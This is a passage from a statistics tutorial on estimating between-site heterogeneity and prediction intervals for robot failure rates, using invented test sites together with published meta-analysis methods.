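τ² = (Q − 9) / (Σw − Σw²/Σw) = 38.1 / (109.7 − 14.9) = 0.40.

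If Q is below 9, the formula gives a negative number, and analysts report zero instead. Here τ, the standard deviation of the true log-odds, is 0.63.

Few people can tell whether 0.40 squared log-odds is a lot. Chatfield, Marquart-Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Report tau or exp(tau) rather than tau-squared in random-effects meta-analyses*, recommend reporting e raised to the power τ when the analysis uses logarithms of ratios. The same conversion works for the odds of failure, and here it gives 1.9. The odds of failure at a site one standard deviation above the middle are therefore 1.9 times those at a middle site, and at a site one standard deviation below, they are the middle site's odds divided by 1.9.

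Failure rates are easier still to understand. If the middling site fails in 5.4% of episodes, about two-thirds of sites have true rates between 2.9% and 9.7%, and 95% have rates between 1.6% and 16.4%. (This is narrower than a proper prediction interval for a new site, because it treats the middle and the spread as known exactly.)

Rücker and colleagues suggest that analysts decide in advance how much heterogeneity would matter. For example, a manufacturer might accept failure rates between 4% and 8% at 95% of sites. That range corresponds to a τ of about 0.19, and the estimate of 0.63 is more than three times as large. This comparison is more useful than an I² of 81% because it helps the manufacturer decide whether the variation is acceptable.

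### A middling site and the average site

A random-effects model weights each site by 1/(v + τ²). Home 2's weight falls from 25.5 to 2.3, and Lab 1's falls from 3.9 to 1.5. The weights are more equal because even an unlimited number of episodes at Home 2 would provide data on only one building. The weighted average of the log-odds becomes −2.87, or a failure rate of 5.4%.

The estimate of 5.4% is lower than the pooled rate of 6.0%, mainly because it is the median failure rate across sites. The model assumes that the log-odds are normally distributed across sites, so half of all sites have log-odds below −2.87. Converting log-odds into rates keeps the sites in the same order, so half of them also have failure rates below 5.4%.

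After the conversion, though, the average rate is higher than the median, because the rates spread out further above the median than below it. A site one standard deviation above the middle has a rate of 9.7%, 4.3 points higher than the median, while a site one standard deviation below has a rate of 2.9%, only 2.5 points lower. Averaging the rates over the whole fitted distribution gives 6.3%, close to the observed 6.0%.

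A company that plans to run the robot for a million episodes in similar buildings should use the average to predict its total failures. If it used the median, 5.4%, it would expect about 54,000 failures instead of 63,000. The median better describes a typical building. The gap between the two grows with τ. If τ were 1.2, a median of 5.4% would correspond to an average of about 9%.

### An interval for τ²

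With only ten sites, the estimate of 0.40 is very uncertain. Veroniki, Jackson and colleagues (2015), in *Methods to estimate the between‐study variance and its uncertainty in meta‐analysis*, reviewed seven ways to calculate a confidence interval for τ². One of the two they recommend is the Q-profile method, which tries out different values of τ² and keeps those that fit the data. For a trial value t, the analyst calculates

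Q(t) = Σ (x − m)² / (v + t),

where m is the average with weights 1/(v + t). If t is the true between-site variance, Q(t) follows a chi-squared distribution with 9 degrees of freedom, and lies between 2.7 and 19.0 in 95% of studies.

At t = 0, Q(t) is 47.1, as before, which is far too high. It falls to 19.0 at t = 0.12 and to 2.7 at t = 1.49, so the 95% interval for τ² is 0.12 to 1.49, and the interval for τ is 0.35 to 1.22. If the median stays at 5.4%, 95% of sites would have failure rates between 2.8% and 10.1% at the low end of the interval, and between 0.5% and 38% at the high end. The sites clearly differ by more than the hypothetical manufacturer would accept, but we can't tell from these data how bad the worst sites are.

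Intervals for τ² are normally wide. *Methods for calculating confidence and credible intervals for the residual between-study variance* gives a medical example in which the Q-profile interval runs from 0.018 to 0.156, nearly a ninefold range, even though I² is 79%. Intervals are most useful when the estimate is zero. For the three invented labs alone, Q is 0.4 on 2 degrees of freedom, so the estimates of τ² and I² are both zero. But the interval for τ² runs from 0 to about 1.5, as high as the interval for all ten sites. Nearly equal failure rates at three labs are therefore compatible with anything from no differences between sites to very large ones.

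### Choosing an estimator

DerSimonian and Laird's method became popular because it needs no repeated calculation, but it can underestimate τ² when the true value is large. Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence, now recommends restricted maximum likelihood (REML) and has made it the default in its software. Ordinary maximum likelihood finds the values of μ and τ² that make the observed log-odds most probable. It tends to underestimate τ² because it treats μ as known, when μ is actually estimated from the same sites, and REML corrects for this.

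The choice can matter. In one set of acupuncture trials that Veroniki and McKenzie use as an illustration, DerSimonian and Laird's method estimated τ² at 1.43 and REML at 2.82. Veroniki and colleagues, who compared 16 estimators, favoured the Paule–Mandel method for yes-or-no outcomes. It picks the value of t at which Q(t) equals its expected value, here 9. For the invented data, the choice hardly matters:

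| Method | τ² | τ | Rate at a middling site |
|---|---|---|---|
| DerSimonian–Laird | 0.40 | 0.63 | 5.4% |
| Paule–Mandel | 0.37 | 0.61 | 5.4% |
| REML | 0.38 | 0.62 | 5.4% |
| Maximum likelihood | 0.33 | 0.58 | 5.4% |
| Binomial model with random site effects | 0.36 | 0.60 | 5.2% |

These differences are tiny compared with an interval from 0.12 to 1.49. A team with ten sites would learn much more from another ten sites than from a better estimator. REML is a sensible default when every site has at least a few failures. DerSimonian and Laird's formula is still convenient for checking a result by hand.

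### Models that use the counts directly

All but the last of the methods in the table work in two stages. They reduce each site's data to a log-odds and a variance, then treat the log-odds as normally distributed and the variance as known. Neither assumption is very good for a site with four failures. *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses* (Deeks, Higgins and colleagues, 2026), a chapter of Cochrane's handbook, warns that rare events can affect the performance of such methods even at risks as high as 1 in 10. Nine of the ten invented sites have failure rates at or below that level. In Veroniki and McKenzie's example of deaths in drug trials, both DerSimonian and Laird's method and REML estimated τ² at zero, which Veroniki and McKenzie present as an underestimate.

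The binomial model with random site effects skips the first stage. It combines the two levels described at the start:

yᵢ ~ Binomial(nᵢ, pᵢ), with ln(pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ)) = μ + uᵢ and uᵢ ~ Normal(0, τ²).

Software finds the μ and τ² that make the observed counts most probable, averaging over all possible values of each uᵢ. There is no v to estimate, so chance variation in a site's failure count no longer affects its weight. This is probably why the binomial model's estimate for the middling site is 5.2% instead of 5.4%. The model's τ² of 0.36 is probably a little low because it comes from ordinary maximum likelihood.

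Jackson, Law and colleagues (2018), in *A comparison of seven random‐effects models for meta‐analyses*, say that one-stage models of this kind could give more accurate results than the conventional method. Bakbergenuly and Kulinskaya (2018), in *Meta-analysis of binary outcomes via generalized linear mixed models*, cautioned that this belief rested on theory and that there were too few simulations to test it. Both papers concern comparisons between two treatments, which are more complicated than a single failure rate. For a robot that fails in a few per cent of episodes, the binomial model is the best choice for the main analysis, particularly if some sites have fewer than about five failures or far fewer episodes than others.

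The beta-binomial model also uses the counts, but assumes that the failure rates themselves, rather than their log-odds, follow a standard distribution called the beta. Its two parameters can be written as the average rate π and a correlation ρ between episodes at the same site. The variance of a site's failure count is then

nπ(1 − π) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ].

The parameter ρ is the intracluster correlation used earlier to calculate effective sample size, and it is about 0.026 for the invented data. The fitted distribution has an average of 6.0%, and 95% of sites have rates between roughly 1% and 15%, much as in the log-odds model. The beta-binomial is convenient when evaluators want the average rate, because it estimates this directly, but it is harder to extend to several policies or to building features. There is no single standard version even for two groups, and *Performance of several types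 of beta-binomial models in comparison to standard approaches* compares four.

### A Bayesian model and its prior

A Bayesian analysis starts with a probability distribution for τ, called the prior, and updates it with the data. The prior should be stated in the protocol, before anyone sees the results. A reasonable prior for failure rates is the positive half of a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. It rules out very little, because it gives a 95% probability that τ is below 1.96, and at that value nearly any failure rate would be possible at some site.

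With this prior, the log-odds and variances in the table of sites give a median estimate for τ of about 0.65 and a 95% interval from 0.37 to 1.2, which is almost the same as the Q-profile interval. A narrower prior, with a standard deviation of 0.5, lowers the median to 0.59 and the upper limit to 1.0. With ten sites, the prior has some influence, but the data mostly determine the estimate.

With the three labs alone, the prior has much more influence. The upper limit for τ is about 1.4 with the wider prior and 0.9 with the narrower one, and the labs' data can't show which is right. Veroniki and colleagues describe a simulation study of 13 priors in which results also varied substantially depending on the prior when there were few studies. Some popular priors regarded as neutral performed badly.

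The Bayesian model is most useful with fewer than about ten sites, provided the team reports results under at least two priors. It avoids estimating τ as exactly zero, which is rarely believable for real buildings, and it carries the uncertainty about τ into any later prediction. If the team has tested similar robots before, a prior based on the spread found in those studies would be better than a general-purpose one.

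### Sites with no failures

If Lab 1 had no failures instead of four, its log-odds would be minus infinity and calculating its variance would require dividing by zero. Two-stage analyses usually handle this with a continuity correction, which adds a small number to both the failures and the safe episodes. Adding 0.5 gives Lab 1 log-odds of −5.99 (a rate of 0.25%) and a variance of 2.0. Adding 0.01 gives it log-odds of −9.90 (a rate of 0.005%) and a variance of 100. The smaller correction makes the site look safer but gives it almost no weight.

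Absurdly, this means the estimated failure rate at a typical site can stay the same or rise when one lab becomes safer. With four failures at Lab 1, the estimate was 5.4%. With no failures there, it is still 5.4% using a correction of 0.5, and it rises to 5.9% using a correction of 0.01. *Meta-analysis with zero-event studies* compared four corrections and found Haldane's, which adds 0.5, to be among the best for estimating an average effect, so it is the one to use if there is no alternative.

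The binomial model needs no correction when a site has no failures, because it assigns a probability of (1 − p)²⁰⁰ to no failures in 200 episodes. *Persistent left ventricular systolic dysfunction at ≥6 months after SARS-CoV-2–associated MIS-C*, a medical review in which seven of ten patient groups had no events, used this model for its main analysis. It applied corrections of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.01 only to test how much the result depended on them. Its original analysis gave an I² of 0%, which the researchers did not treat as evidence that the groups were alike.

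### When the site changes which policy is safer

So far there has been one policy. If the evaluators test two, each site can matter in two ways. A dark hallway might make both policies more dangerous to the same degree, or it might affect one much more than the other. Bloom and colleagues separate these in their model for multi-site trials, and a version for failure rates is

ln(p/(1 − p)) = aᵢ + bᵢT,

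where T is 0 for the current policy and 1 for the new one. The term aᵢ is the log-odds of failure at site i under the current policy, and bᵢ is the change in log-odds when the new policy replaces it there. A hallway that harms both policies equally changes aᵢ and leaves bᵢ alone. If bᵢ differs between sites, there is a site-by-policy interaction.

The new policy is safer at site i whenever bᵢ is negative, regardless of aᵢ, so only the interaction can change which policy is safer there.

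The evaluators estimate the interaction by running both policies at every site and subtracting one observed log-odds from the other. The variance of this difference is the sum of the two values of v. They then calculate Q and τ² from the ten differences as before. Suppose the team runs a new policy, trained mostly on recordings from homes, for 200 episodes at each invented site. It fails 9, 11 and 10 times in the labs, 9, 8 and 8 times in the offices, and 6, 12, 8 and 9 times in the homes.

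| Type of site | Current policy | New policy |
|---|---|---|
| Labs | 15 failures (2.5%) | 30 failures (5.0%) |
| Offices | 25 failures (4.2%) | 25 failures (4.2%) |
| Homes | 80 failures (10.0%) | 35 failures (4.4%) |
| All sites | 120 failures (6.0%) | 90 failures (4.5%) |

The new policy has a quarter fewer failures overall (last row), but the difference between the policies varies by site. The Q for these differences is 19.7 on 9 degrees of freedom, and chance alone would produce a value at least that large about 2% of the time. The differences average −0.20, with an interaction variance of 0.27, or a standard deviation of 0.52 between sites. If they are normally distributed, the new policy is safer at about 65% of sites and more dangerous at about 35%. The company should install it in homes and keep the current policy in labs, rather than install it everywhere.

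The earlier policy halved the odds of failure at every site, so bᵢ is −0.69 everywhere and the interaction variance is zero.

An interaction is harder to detect than a difference in failure rates between sites, because each difference between policies contains the noise of two counts. In this example, the typical noise variance is 0.23, compared with 0.095 for the current policy alone. Even if the failure rate doubles in labs and halves in homes, the interaction is barely detectable. A team that finds no significant interaction should therefore report an interval for the interaction's variance, and shouldn't assume that the policy that is safer on average is safer at every site.

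Some analyses leave out the interaction between site and policy. Gläßer and colleagues describe a logistic model as a check on their comparison of two robots. The model lets the gap between the robots differ for doors and drawers, and includes a random effect for each shelf layout. But it has no term for a layout that suits one robot better than the other, so any such effect would end up in the other terms. A fuller model for several policies would include a random effect for each site and another for each combination of site and policy. Fitting it requires repeated episodes of every policy at every site, because with only one attempt each, an interaction can't be distinguished from chance.

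Bloom and colleagues recommend estimating the variance of bᵢ by giving each site its own intercept, with no assumption about how the aᵢ are distributed, and treating only the bᵢ as draws from a distribution. This protects the estimate if the share of episodes given to each policy varies between sites. If evaluators ran the new policy mostly in homes, for instance, the danger of homes could appear as an effect of the policy in an ordinary random-effects model. However, the method doesn't estimate the variance of aᵢ, which is how much the failure rate differs between buildings. A safety evaluator needs both variances and should fit a separate model for each.

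In the example, the new policy also seems to help most where the current one is worst. Part of that pattern comes from chance, a problem that *Estimating treatment-effect heterogeneity across sites* warns about. If Home 2 was unlucky and had 30 failures when 25 would have been normal, its failure rate under the current policy looks too high, so its improvement under the new one looks too large. Across the ten sites, the covariance between the current log-odds and the change is −0.48, of which −0.13 comes from chance variation in the current policy's counts. Subtracting that leaves −0.35, so most of the pattern is real. With only 50 episodes per site, chance alone would produce a covariance of about −0.5, and even a policy that changed nothing would seem to help most at the worst sites.

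## Predicting the failure rate at a site not yet tested

Someone who plans to install the robot in an eleventh building has no failure data from that building. The best available guide is the spread of failure rates across the ten tested sites. A prediction interval uses that spread to give a range for the failure rate at the new site.

Most meta-analysts use the formula that Higgins and colleagues proposed, usually under the name Higgins–Thompson–Spiegelhalter interval. The new site's log-odds can differ from the estimated average for two reasons. The site itself differs from the true average, with variance τ², and the estimate of the average is also slightly wrong, with variance SE², where SE is its standard error. If the two errors are independent, their variances add up, and the interval is

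m ± t × √(τ² + SE²),

where m is the weighted average of the log-odds. If the evaluators knew τ² exactly, t would be 1.96. Because they have to estimate it from the same few sites, Higgins and colleagues take a larger multiplier from the t-distribution with k − 2 degrees of freedom, where k is the number of sites.

For the ten invented sites, m is −2.87 and τ² is 0.40. The random-effects weights add up to 19.3, so SE is 1/√19.3, or 0.228. With 8 degrees of freedom t is 2.306, and the interval is

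−2.87 ± 2.306 × √(0.40 + 0.052) = −2.87 ± 1.55,

which runs from −4.42 to −1.32. In failure rates, that is 1.2% to 21%. The 95% confidence interval for the average leaves out τ² and runs from −2.87 − 1.96 × 0.228 to −2.87 + 1.96 × 0.228, or from 3.5% to 8.2%.

More testing affects the two intervals very differently. The table assumes that the estimates of m and τ² stay the same.

| Design | Confidence interval for the average | Prediction interval for a new site |
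|---|---|---|
| 10 sites, 200 episodes each | 3.5% to 8.2% | 1.2% to 21% |
| 10 sites, unlimited episodes | 3.7% to 7.8% | 1.2% to 21% |
| 100 sites, 200 episodes each | 4.7% to 6.1% | 1.6% to 17% |

With 100 sites, the confidence interval is less than a third as wide. The prediction interval is only a little narrower, because most of its width comes from real differences between buildings.

### The chance of exceeding a limit

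The same formula gives the chance that a new site's failure rate exceeds the maximum that people deciding where to use a robot will accept. If that limit is 10%, its log-odds are −2.20, which is 0.67 above the average. Dividing this difference by √(0.40 + 0.052) = 0.67 gives 1.0. A t-distribution with 8 degrees of freedom exceeds 1.0 about 17% of the time, so the chance that the new site's true failure rate is above 10% is roughly one in six. Treating m and τ² as exactly known would give 14%.

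By the same calculation, the chance that a new site's failure rate exceeds 5% is about 54%. The chance is 6% or 7% for exceeding 15%, and about 3% for exceeding 20%. A one-sided limit can be more useful than an interval, because an unusually low failure rate is unlikely to be a concern. Here the 95% upper limit is 17%.

*Plea for routinely presenting prediction intervals in meta-analysis* (IntHout, Ioannidis and colleagues, 2016) applies the same method to a medical example. In seven trials of steroids for nasal polyps, symptoms improved on average by 0.51 standard deviations more than with a placebo, with a confidence interval from 0.07 to 0.96. The prediction interval ran from an improvement of 1.60 to a worsening of 0.58. The paper estimates a 14.7% chance that the treatment would do nothing or cause harm in a new setting, although the average benefit was statistically significant.

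This is common in medicine. IntHout and colleagues calculated prediction intervals for 479 meta-analyses from the Cochrane database that had a statistically significant average effect and some heterogeneity. In 72.4% of them, the interval included zero effect or an effect in the opposite direction. In 20.3%, it included an effect as large as the average but in the opposite direction. When I² was above 60%, only 5 of 206 intervals excluded zero effect.

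These figures don't mean that 72% of the treatments really fail somewhere. Matrai, Koi and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis*, argue that a share this high was to be expected, because most of the meta-analyses had few studies and prediction intervals based on few studies are usually wider than the true spread. This is probably only part of the explanation, since IntHout and colleagues found similar shares in meta-analyses with more than six studies (74%) and in smaller ones (69%). But larger meta-analyses can detect smaller effects, and a prediction interval around a small effect is more likely to include zero.

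For a robot, the threshold is a chosen limit rather than zero, but the mistake is the same. A manufacturer that reported only the confidence interval of 3.5% to 8.2% would give the impression that the robot meets a 10% limit at every site.

### Too few sites and uneven testing

The formula is an approximation. In *Random effects meta-analysis*, Partlett and Riley (2016) used simulations to test how well a nominal 95% interval performs. They generated 10,000 artificial meta-analyses for each combination of conditions. For each meta-analysis, they calculated the interval, drew the true effect of one more study, and checked whether the interval contained that effect. The table gives their results for studies of similar size. Its columns differ in the ratio of τ² to the noise variance in a single study.

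| Studies | τ² ten times the noise | τ² equal to the noise | τ² half the noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 99.6% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 94.9% | 92.8% | 95.0% |
| 10 | 94.6% | 88.3% | 87.2% |
| 100 | 94.6% | 94.9% | 94.5% |

With three studies, t is 12.7, so the interval is too wide to be useful. With ten, t is 2.3, which is too small to compensate when τ² is badly underestimated. Such underestimates are more common when noise is large relative to the real variation. In the ten-site data, τ² is about four times the typical noise, so the interval's coverage is probably between 88% and 95%.

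Uneven testing can reduce coverage further. With five studies and τ² equal to the noise, making one study ten times as large as the others lowered coverage from 92.8% to 87.2%. A robotics team would have this imbalance if it ran 2,000 episodes in its own lab and 200 in each of four homes. With 100 studies of very different sizes and little heterogeneity, however, the intervals were too wide, with 99% coverage.

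Partlett and Riley simulated normally distributed outcomes, and they warn that rare yes-or-no outcomes may behave differently. *Prediction intervals for random-effects meta-analysis* (Nagashima, Noma and Furukawa, 2018) includes a test with simulated counts, though for comparisons between two treatments. The standard interval's coverage was again too high with three studies, and too low with six or more unless τ² was large or there were nearly 100 studies. In another test, with 3 to 25 studies of very uneven size, its coverage was only about 90%.

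With very few sites, the prediction interval can depend heavily on the choice of formula. For the three invented labs, the estimated τ² is zero. The original formula uses k − 2 degrees of freedom, which is one here, and gives an interval of 0.1% to 42%. Cochrane now recommends k − 1, which gives 0.8% to 7.4%. Its software can also use a multiplier of 1.96, which gives 1.5% to 4.2%. With ten sites, the choice between k − 2 and k − 1 changes the upper end by less than a percentage point. Cochrane warns that intervals from few studies can look spuriously wide or spuriously narrow, and encourages their use only with about five studies or more.

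### When the estimate of τ² is zero

When the estimated variance between buildings is zero, only SE² remains under the square root. The prediction interval is then little wider than the confidence interval for the average, as if the evaluators had shown that all buildings are alike.

If the team had tested only the three labs and three offices, Q would be 3.5 on 5 degrees of freedom, so the estimate of τ² would be zero. The average failure rate would be 3.5%, with a prediction interval of 2.3% to 5.3%. That interval may be too narrow, because the 1,200 episodes at these six sites include so few failures that the estimate of τ² could easily be zero even if the true failure rates differed moderately.

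When the estimated heterogeneity is zero, IntHout and colleagues suggest recalculating the interval with a small amount of heterogeneity. They did this for 441 significant meta-analyses with an estimated I² of zero, setting I² to 20%, and three-quarters of the intervals then included the value for no effect. For the six sites, the same check sets τ² to 0.04 and widens the interval to about 1.6%–7.0%. An evaluator who gets an estimate of zero should report the wider interval as well.

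### Site effects that are not normal

The interval also assumes that the log-odds are normally distributed across sites. If a few buildings are far more dangerous than the rest, the true distribution has a long upper tail, and the interval may not cover those buildings.

Matrai and colleagues tested skewed distributions and one with two peaks, as might arise from a mixture of labs and homes. Average coverage was much the same as with a normal distribution. This is mildly reassuring, but coverage doesn't distinguish failure rates above the interval from those below it. An interval could cover 95% of new sites while the other 5% all have failure rates above it, which is twice the 2.5% a safety evaluator would expect.

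Chebyshev's inequality gives an interval without assuming the distribution's shape, but Higgins and colleagues call such intervals impractically wide. The inequality guarantees that at least 95% of any distribution lies within 4.47 standard deviations of its mean. For the ten sites, that range would be 0.3% to 49%, even if m and τ were exactly right.

Some of the spread may come from differences in bias between sites rather than from the buildings. Higgins and colleagues separate real diversity between studies from differences in bias, and argue that a prediction should include only the diversity. If a fifth of the estimated τ² came from judges being stricter at some sites than at others, removing that fifth would narrow the robot's interval to about 1.4% to 19%. The evaluators can rarely measure that share afterwards, which is another reason for central scoring.

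### Coverage of a single interval

Even if coverage is exactly 95%, a single interval may contain the rates of more or fewer than 95% of future sites, because the 95% is an average over many hypothetical studies, each with its own interval. Matrai and colleagues used 3,024 simulated scenarios to examine how much coverage varies from one interval to the next.

With few studies, the share of true effects that a prediction interval covered varied widely. In one scenario with five studies and an I² of 71%, about 60% of the intervals from the best-performing method covered more than 99% of true effects. A minority covered only 20–60%, which brought the average down to about 95%. With little heterogeneity, many of the standard intervals covered only about 40% of true effects even with 30 studies, because the estimate of τ² was often zero.

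Matrai and colleagues therefore advise against reporting a prediction interval for fewer than 15 studies, or fewer than 30 if I² is below 50%. Their rule would exclude the ten-site interval, which seems too strict for a safety evaluation. If evaluators omit the prediction interval, readers will probably treat the confidence interval of 3.5% to 8.2% as a forecast, which is a worse error. It is better to report the prediction interval with a table of the individual sites and a warning that the interval may be much too narrow or too wide.

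A tolerance interval is designed to contain at least a stated share of sites with a stated confidence, which is a stronger guarantee than containing that share on average. For the ten sites, a standard normal-theory calculation on the observed log-odds gives a range of about 0.5% to 35%, which should contain the failure rates of at least 95% of sites, with 95% confidence. This range is slightly too wide because the observed log-odds include chance variation, but it gives a fair idea of how little can be guaranteed from ten sites.

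### Allowing for uncertainty in τ²

Nagashima and colleagues attribute the standard interval's poor coverage to treating a single estimate of τ² as the true value. The t-distribution only roughly corrects for this. Their alternative draws many plausible values of τ² from a confidence distribution.

A confidence distribution combines the confidence intervals at every level into one distribution. The Q-profile method can produce one for τ² by matching Q(t) to every percentile of the chi-squared distribution, instead of only the two that gave the 95% limits. For the ten sites, half of this distribution lies between about 0.27 and 0.62.

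Nagashima and colleagues use a slightly different distribution, based on the ordinary Q, and repeat the following steps thousands of times:

1. Draw a value of τ² from its confidence distribution.
2. Recalculate the weighted average and its standard error with that value.
3. Draw a random error for the average, from a t-distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom.
4. Draw a random difference for the new site, from a normal distribution with variance τ².
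5. Add the two to the average and record the result.

The prediction interval is the middle 95% of the recorded results. This procedure is a parametric bootstrap, which simulates data from a fitted model. In most of the simulations that tested it, coverage was close to 95%, even with three studies. The lowest figures were around 93%, when τ² was very small. For three published sets of studies, the new intervals were 29%, 11% and 31% wider than the standard ones.

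*Edgington's Method for Random-Effects Meta-Analysis Part II* (Kronthaler and Held, 2025) also draws τ² at random, but estimates the average differently. For any proposed value of the average, each study gives a p-value, which measures how compatible its result is with that value. Edgington's method adds up these p-values. Repeating this for every proposed value produces a confidence distribution for the average, which can be lopsided if the studies' results are. The standard interval is always symmetrical on the log-odds scale, so it can't reflect the skew caused by a few unusually dangerous sites.

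Their example uses seven trials of corticosteroids for patients in hospital with COVID-19. The estimate of τ² was only 0.03, but its confidence interval ran from 0.00 to 2.13. The standard method gave a 9% chance that the drugs would fail to reduce deaths in a new setting, the bootstrap gave 13%, and the full version of the new method gave 26%. The results differ partly because Edgington's method also estimated a smaller average benefit. With seven studies, the choice of method can greatly change the estimated chance of failure.

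In 4,000 simulated meta-analyses per scenario, the full version of Edgington's method and the bootstrap both usually had close to 95% coverage when there were more than three studies. With 5 to 50 studies, the standard interval's coverage was too low when I² was 30% or 60%, but good when I² was 90%. A simpler version of Edgington's method, which treated τ² as known, often had less than 80% coverage with three studies. This is good evidence that the uncertainty in τ² is the main problem. However, Kronthaler and Held simulated only differences in means, so their results may not hold for a robot that fails in four of 200 episodes.

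The choice of method makes very little difference for the ten invented sites. Drawing τ² from the Q-profile distribution, with a normal distribution for the average, gives an interval of roughly 1% to 20%. The Bayesian model with the wider prior gives nearly the same interval. The methods agree because the standard formula works best when sites are equally large and clearly different from each other, as these are.

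They would disagree more for a team with six sites and few failures. Partlett and Riley suggest a Bayesian analysis in such cases, with a prior for τ² based on earlier meta-analyses. That seems the best option for robots too, but hardly any robot studies have measured τ², so for now the prior would be mostly guesswork.

### The worst of the tested sites

A much simpler argument avoids both τ² and the normal distribution. Suppose that nothing known in advance distinguishes the new site from the k tested ones. Then each of the k + 1 sites is equally likely to have the highest failure rate, and the chance that it is the new one is

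1/(k + 1).

With ten tested sites, the chance that an eleventh is worse than all of them is 1/11, or 9%. The team needs 19 tested sites to bring that chance down to 5% (1/20), and 99 to bring it down to 1%. If the team instead predicts that the new site's rate will fall between the lowest and highest tested rates, the chance of being wrong is 2/(k + 1), where k is the number of tested sites. Bringing that chance down to 5% takes 39 sites.

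Like the coverage of a prediction interval, the 1/(k + 1) is an average over many possible studies. One set of 19 sites may happen to include no dangerous buildings, and then more than 5% of all buildings will be worse than the worst one tested. To be 95% confident that no more than 5% of buildings are worse, the team needs at least 59 sites, the smallest k for which 0.95ᵏ is at most 0.05.

The argument applies to true failure rates, which nobody observes. It also applies to observed rates if the team tests the new site in the same way, with 200 episodes. The eleventh site then has a 9% chance, or slightly less because of ties, of having more than Home 2's 30 failures. But a family cares about the true rate in its home, and the chance that this rate exceeds the highest observed rate can be much greater than 9%. If ten sites have 20 episodes each and no failures, the highest observed rate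 is 0%, and the true rate at almost any new site will be above it.

A safer approach is to calculate an upper confidence limit for each tested site and use the highest. The new site's true rate can exceed that limit only if the new site is worse than all k tested sites or the limit for the worst tested site was too low. The first has a chance of 1/(k + 1), and the second has a chance of at most 5% with 95% limits.

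Among the ten sites, Home 2 has the highest limit, at about 20%. The chance that a new site's true rate is above 20% is therefore at most 9% + 5%, or 14%. The normal model put it at about 3%, so much of that model's apparent precision comes from its assumption about the shape of the distribution. A 95% claim would now require 39 sites with 97.5% limits, since 1/40 + 2.5% is 5%. Very few robotics teams have tested one policy at so many sites, so most will have to rely on a model.

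### Why tests in labs don't cover homes

Every method so far depends on exchangeability. Higgins and colleagues define it as a judgement, made before seeing the results, that the true effects may differ but nobody can say which will be larger. Formally, relabelling the effects does not change their joint probability distribution.

Labs and homes fail this test, because anyone who knows that one site is a bare laboratory and another is a house with small children would expect more failures in the house. The prediction interval from the three labs and three offices was 2.3% to 5.3%, but the four homes had rates of 6%, 9%, 10% and 15%, all above it. Three of the four were still above the interval after the check that set I² to 20%. Testing more labs and offices would not have helped, because the interval describes only the next lab or office.

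The worst-of-k argument fails in the same way. A company could test 19 labs, find a highest failure rate of 4%, and say that a new site has only a 5% chance of being worse. That figure would be correct only if the new site were another lab, so the company couldn't apply it to a kitchen.

The interval from all ten sites combines three labs, three offices and four homes. If the next site is known to be a home, the prediction should use that information. Higgins and colleagues describe a weaker assumption, partial exchangeability, under which sites are exchangeable only after allowing for known differences. The simplest way to apply it here is to calculate the interval from the four homes alone.

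| Sites used | Middling site | Prediction interval | Chance of exceeding 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 5.4% | 1.2% to 21% | 17% |
| Four homes | 9.9% | 1.9% to 38% | 48% |

The chance that a new home exceeds the 10% limit is nearly three times the figure for all ten sites. The interval is also much wider, although the homes vary less among themselves than the ten sites do (τ² is 0.11 instead of 0.40), because four homes leave only 2 degrees of freedom, which raises t to 4.3. The evaluators therefore have to choose between a fairly precise prediction for a mixture of buildings and a vague one for homes. The family needs the prediction for homes, and testing more homes would improve it.

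Exchangeability can also fail over time. If the company updates the policy before installing the robot in the eleventh building, the failure rates at the first ten sites were measured on a different policy. Exchangeability also fails if the company's engineers mounted the cameras at the ten test sites but the family in the eleventh building has to mount them without help.

### Sites chosen by hand

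Robotics teams rarely choose their test sites at random, but this doesn't automatically rule out predicting the failure rate at a new site. According to Higgins and colleagues, a random-effects model doesn't require the studies (here, the test sites) to be a random sample, although people often think it does. The model assumes that the sites are exchangeable, which requires only that nobody has a reason to expect the new site to be better or worse than the tested ones.

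Teams usually have a reason for the sites they pick by hand. They might avoid houses with dogs, for example. In the HomeLoop simulation, the model did much better in the house the researchers designed by hand than in the ten others.

If the team can't defend exchangeability, it can still report the interval as a description of the sites it tested. Cochrane considers this interpretation more useful than a forecast, even for ordinary meta-analyses. In the robot example, the evaluators would say that true failure rates at sites like these ten probably range from about 1% to 21%, and make no claim about customers' homes. They could also say that at least one ordinary home had a failure rate of around 15%, which is true regardless of how they found that home.

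Knowing how the team chose the sites can also show whether 1/(k + 1) is too high or too low. If the team deliberately chose difficult buildings, and was right about which ones are difficult, an ordinary new site has less than a 1/(k + 1) chance of being worse than the worst one tested. If it chose easy buildings, the chance is greater, so with ten easy sites it is at least 9%.

The only direct test of the interval is to compare its predictions with results at new sites. The team could publish the interval before the next 20 installations, then run enough episodes at each to estimate the failure rate. If the interval covered 95% of such sites, four or more true rates would fall outside it less than 2% of the time. Noise would push a few more of the observed rates outside, so the team would have to allow for that. A larger excess would mean that the original ten sites gave too narrow an interval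 by chance or that customers' buildings are not like those sites. In either case, the company should stop using the interval.

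## Finding out why sites differ

If a company counts failures at each site and finds that its robot fails more often in homes than in labs, it could stop selling the robot to families. To make the robot safer in homes, it has to know what causes the failures there, which the counts don't show.

A site could be worse than average because of its layout and clutter, its lighting, its objects, the people in the room, the individual robot and its calibration, the operator, or the tasks run there. The two-level model combines all of these into a single term, uᵢ. Suppose Home 2 has a dim kitchen, a toddler, a slightly bent camera bracket and a nervous operator. Any of these could explain its 30 failures in 200 episodes, and another 2,000 episodes under the same conditions would not help distinguish between them.

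The choice of tasks can easily outweigh every other difference between sites. In RoboColosseum, Nguyen and colleagues found a success rate of 30.7% on tasks rated 1–4 for difficulty and 0.4% on the hardest tasks. A robot would therefore score very badly at a site where the evaluator chose hard tasks, whatever the building was like.

Individual robots can differ too, though the evidence is mixed. *Learning from Fleet Experience* tested each policy 60 times on each of two robots of the same model. One policy for plugging in a phone charger succeeded 43 times on one robot and 28 times on the other. That was the largest gap among 54 pairs, and overall the pairs differed only slightly more than expected by chance. Human operators varied more. When six of them steered the robots by hand to pack a phone into its box, one succeeded in 5 of 20 attempts and two others succeeded in 19 each. An evaluator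 who only resets the scene and holds the stop button has less influence than an operator, but RoboChallenge also found that scores depended on who ran the tests.

The same project shows how hard it is to find the cause of a difference afterwards. During a training run with 96 robots, Robots 3 and 4 succeeded in most of their episodes, while Robots 6 and 7 failed in most of theirs. Each robot worked at its own station, so the difference could have come from the robot, the station or the people there.

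### Comparing types of site

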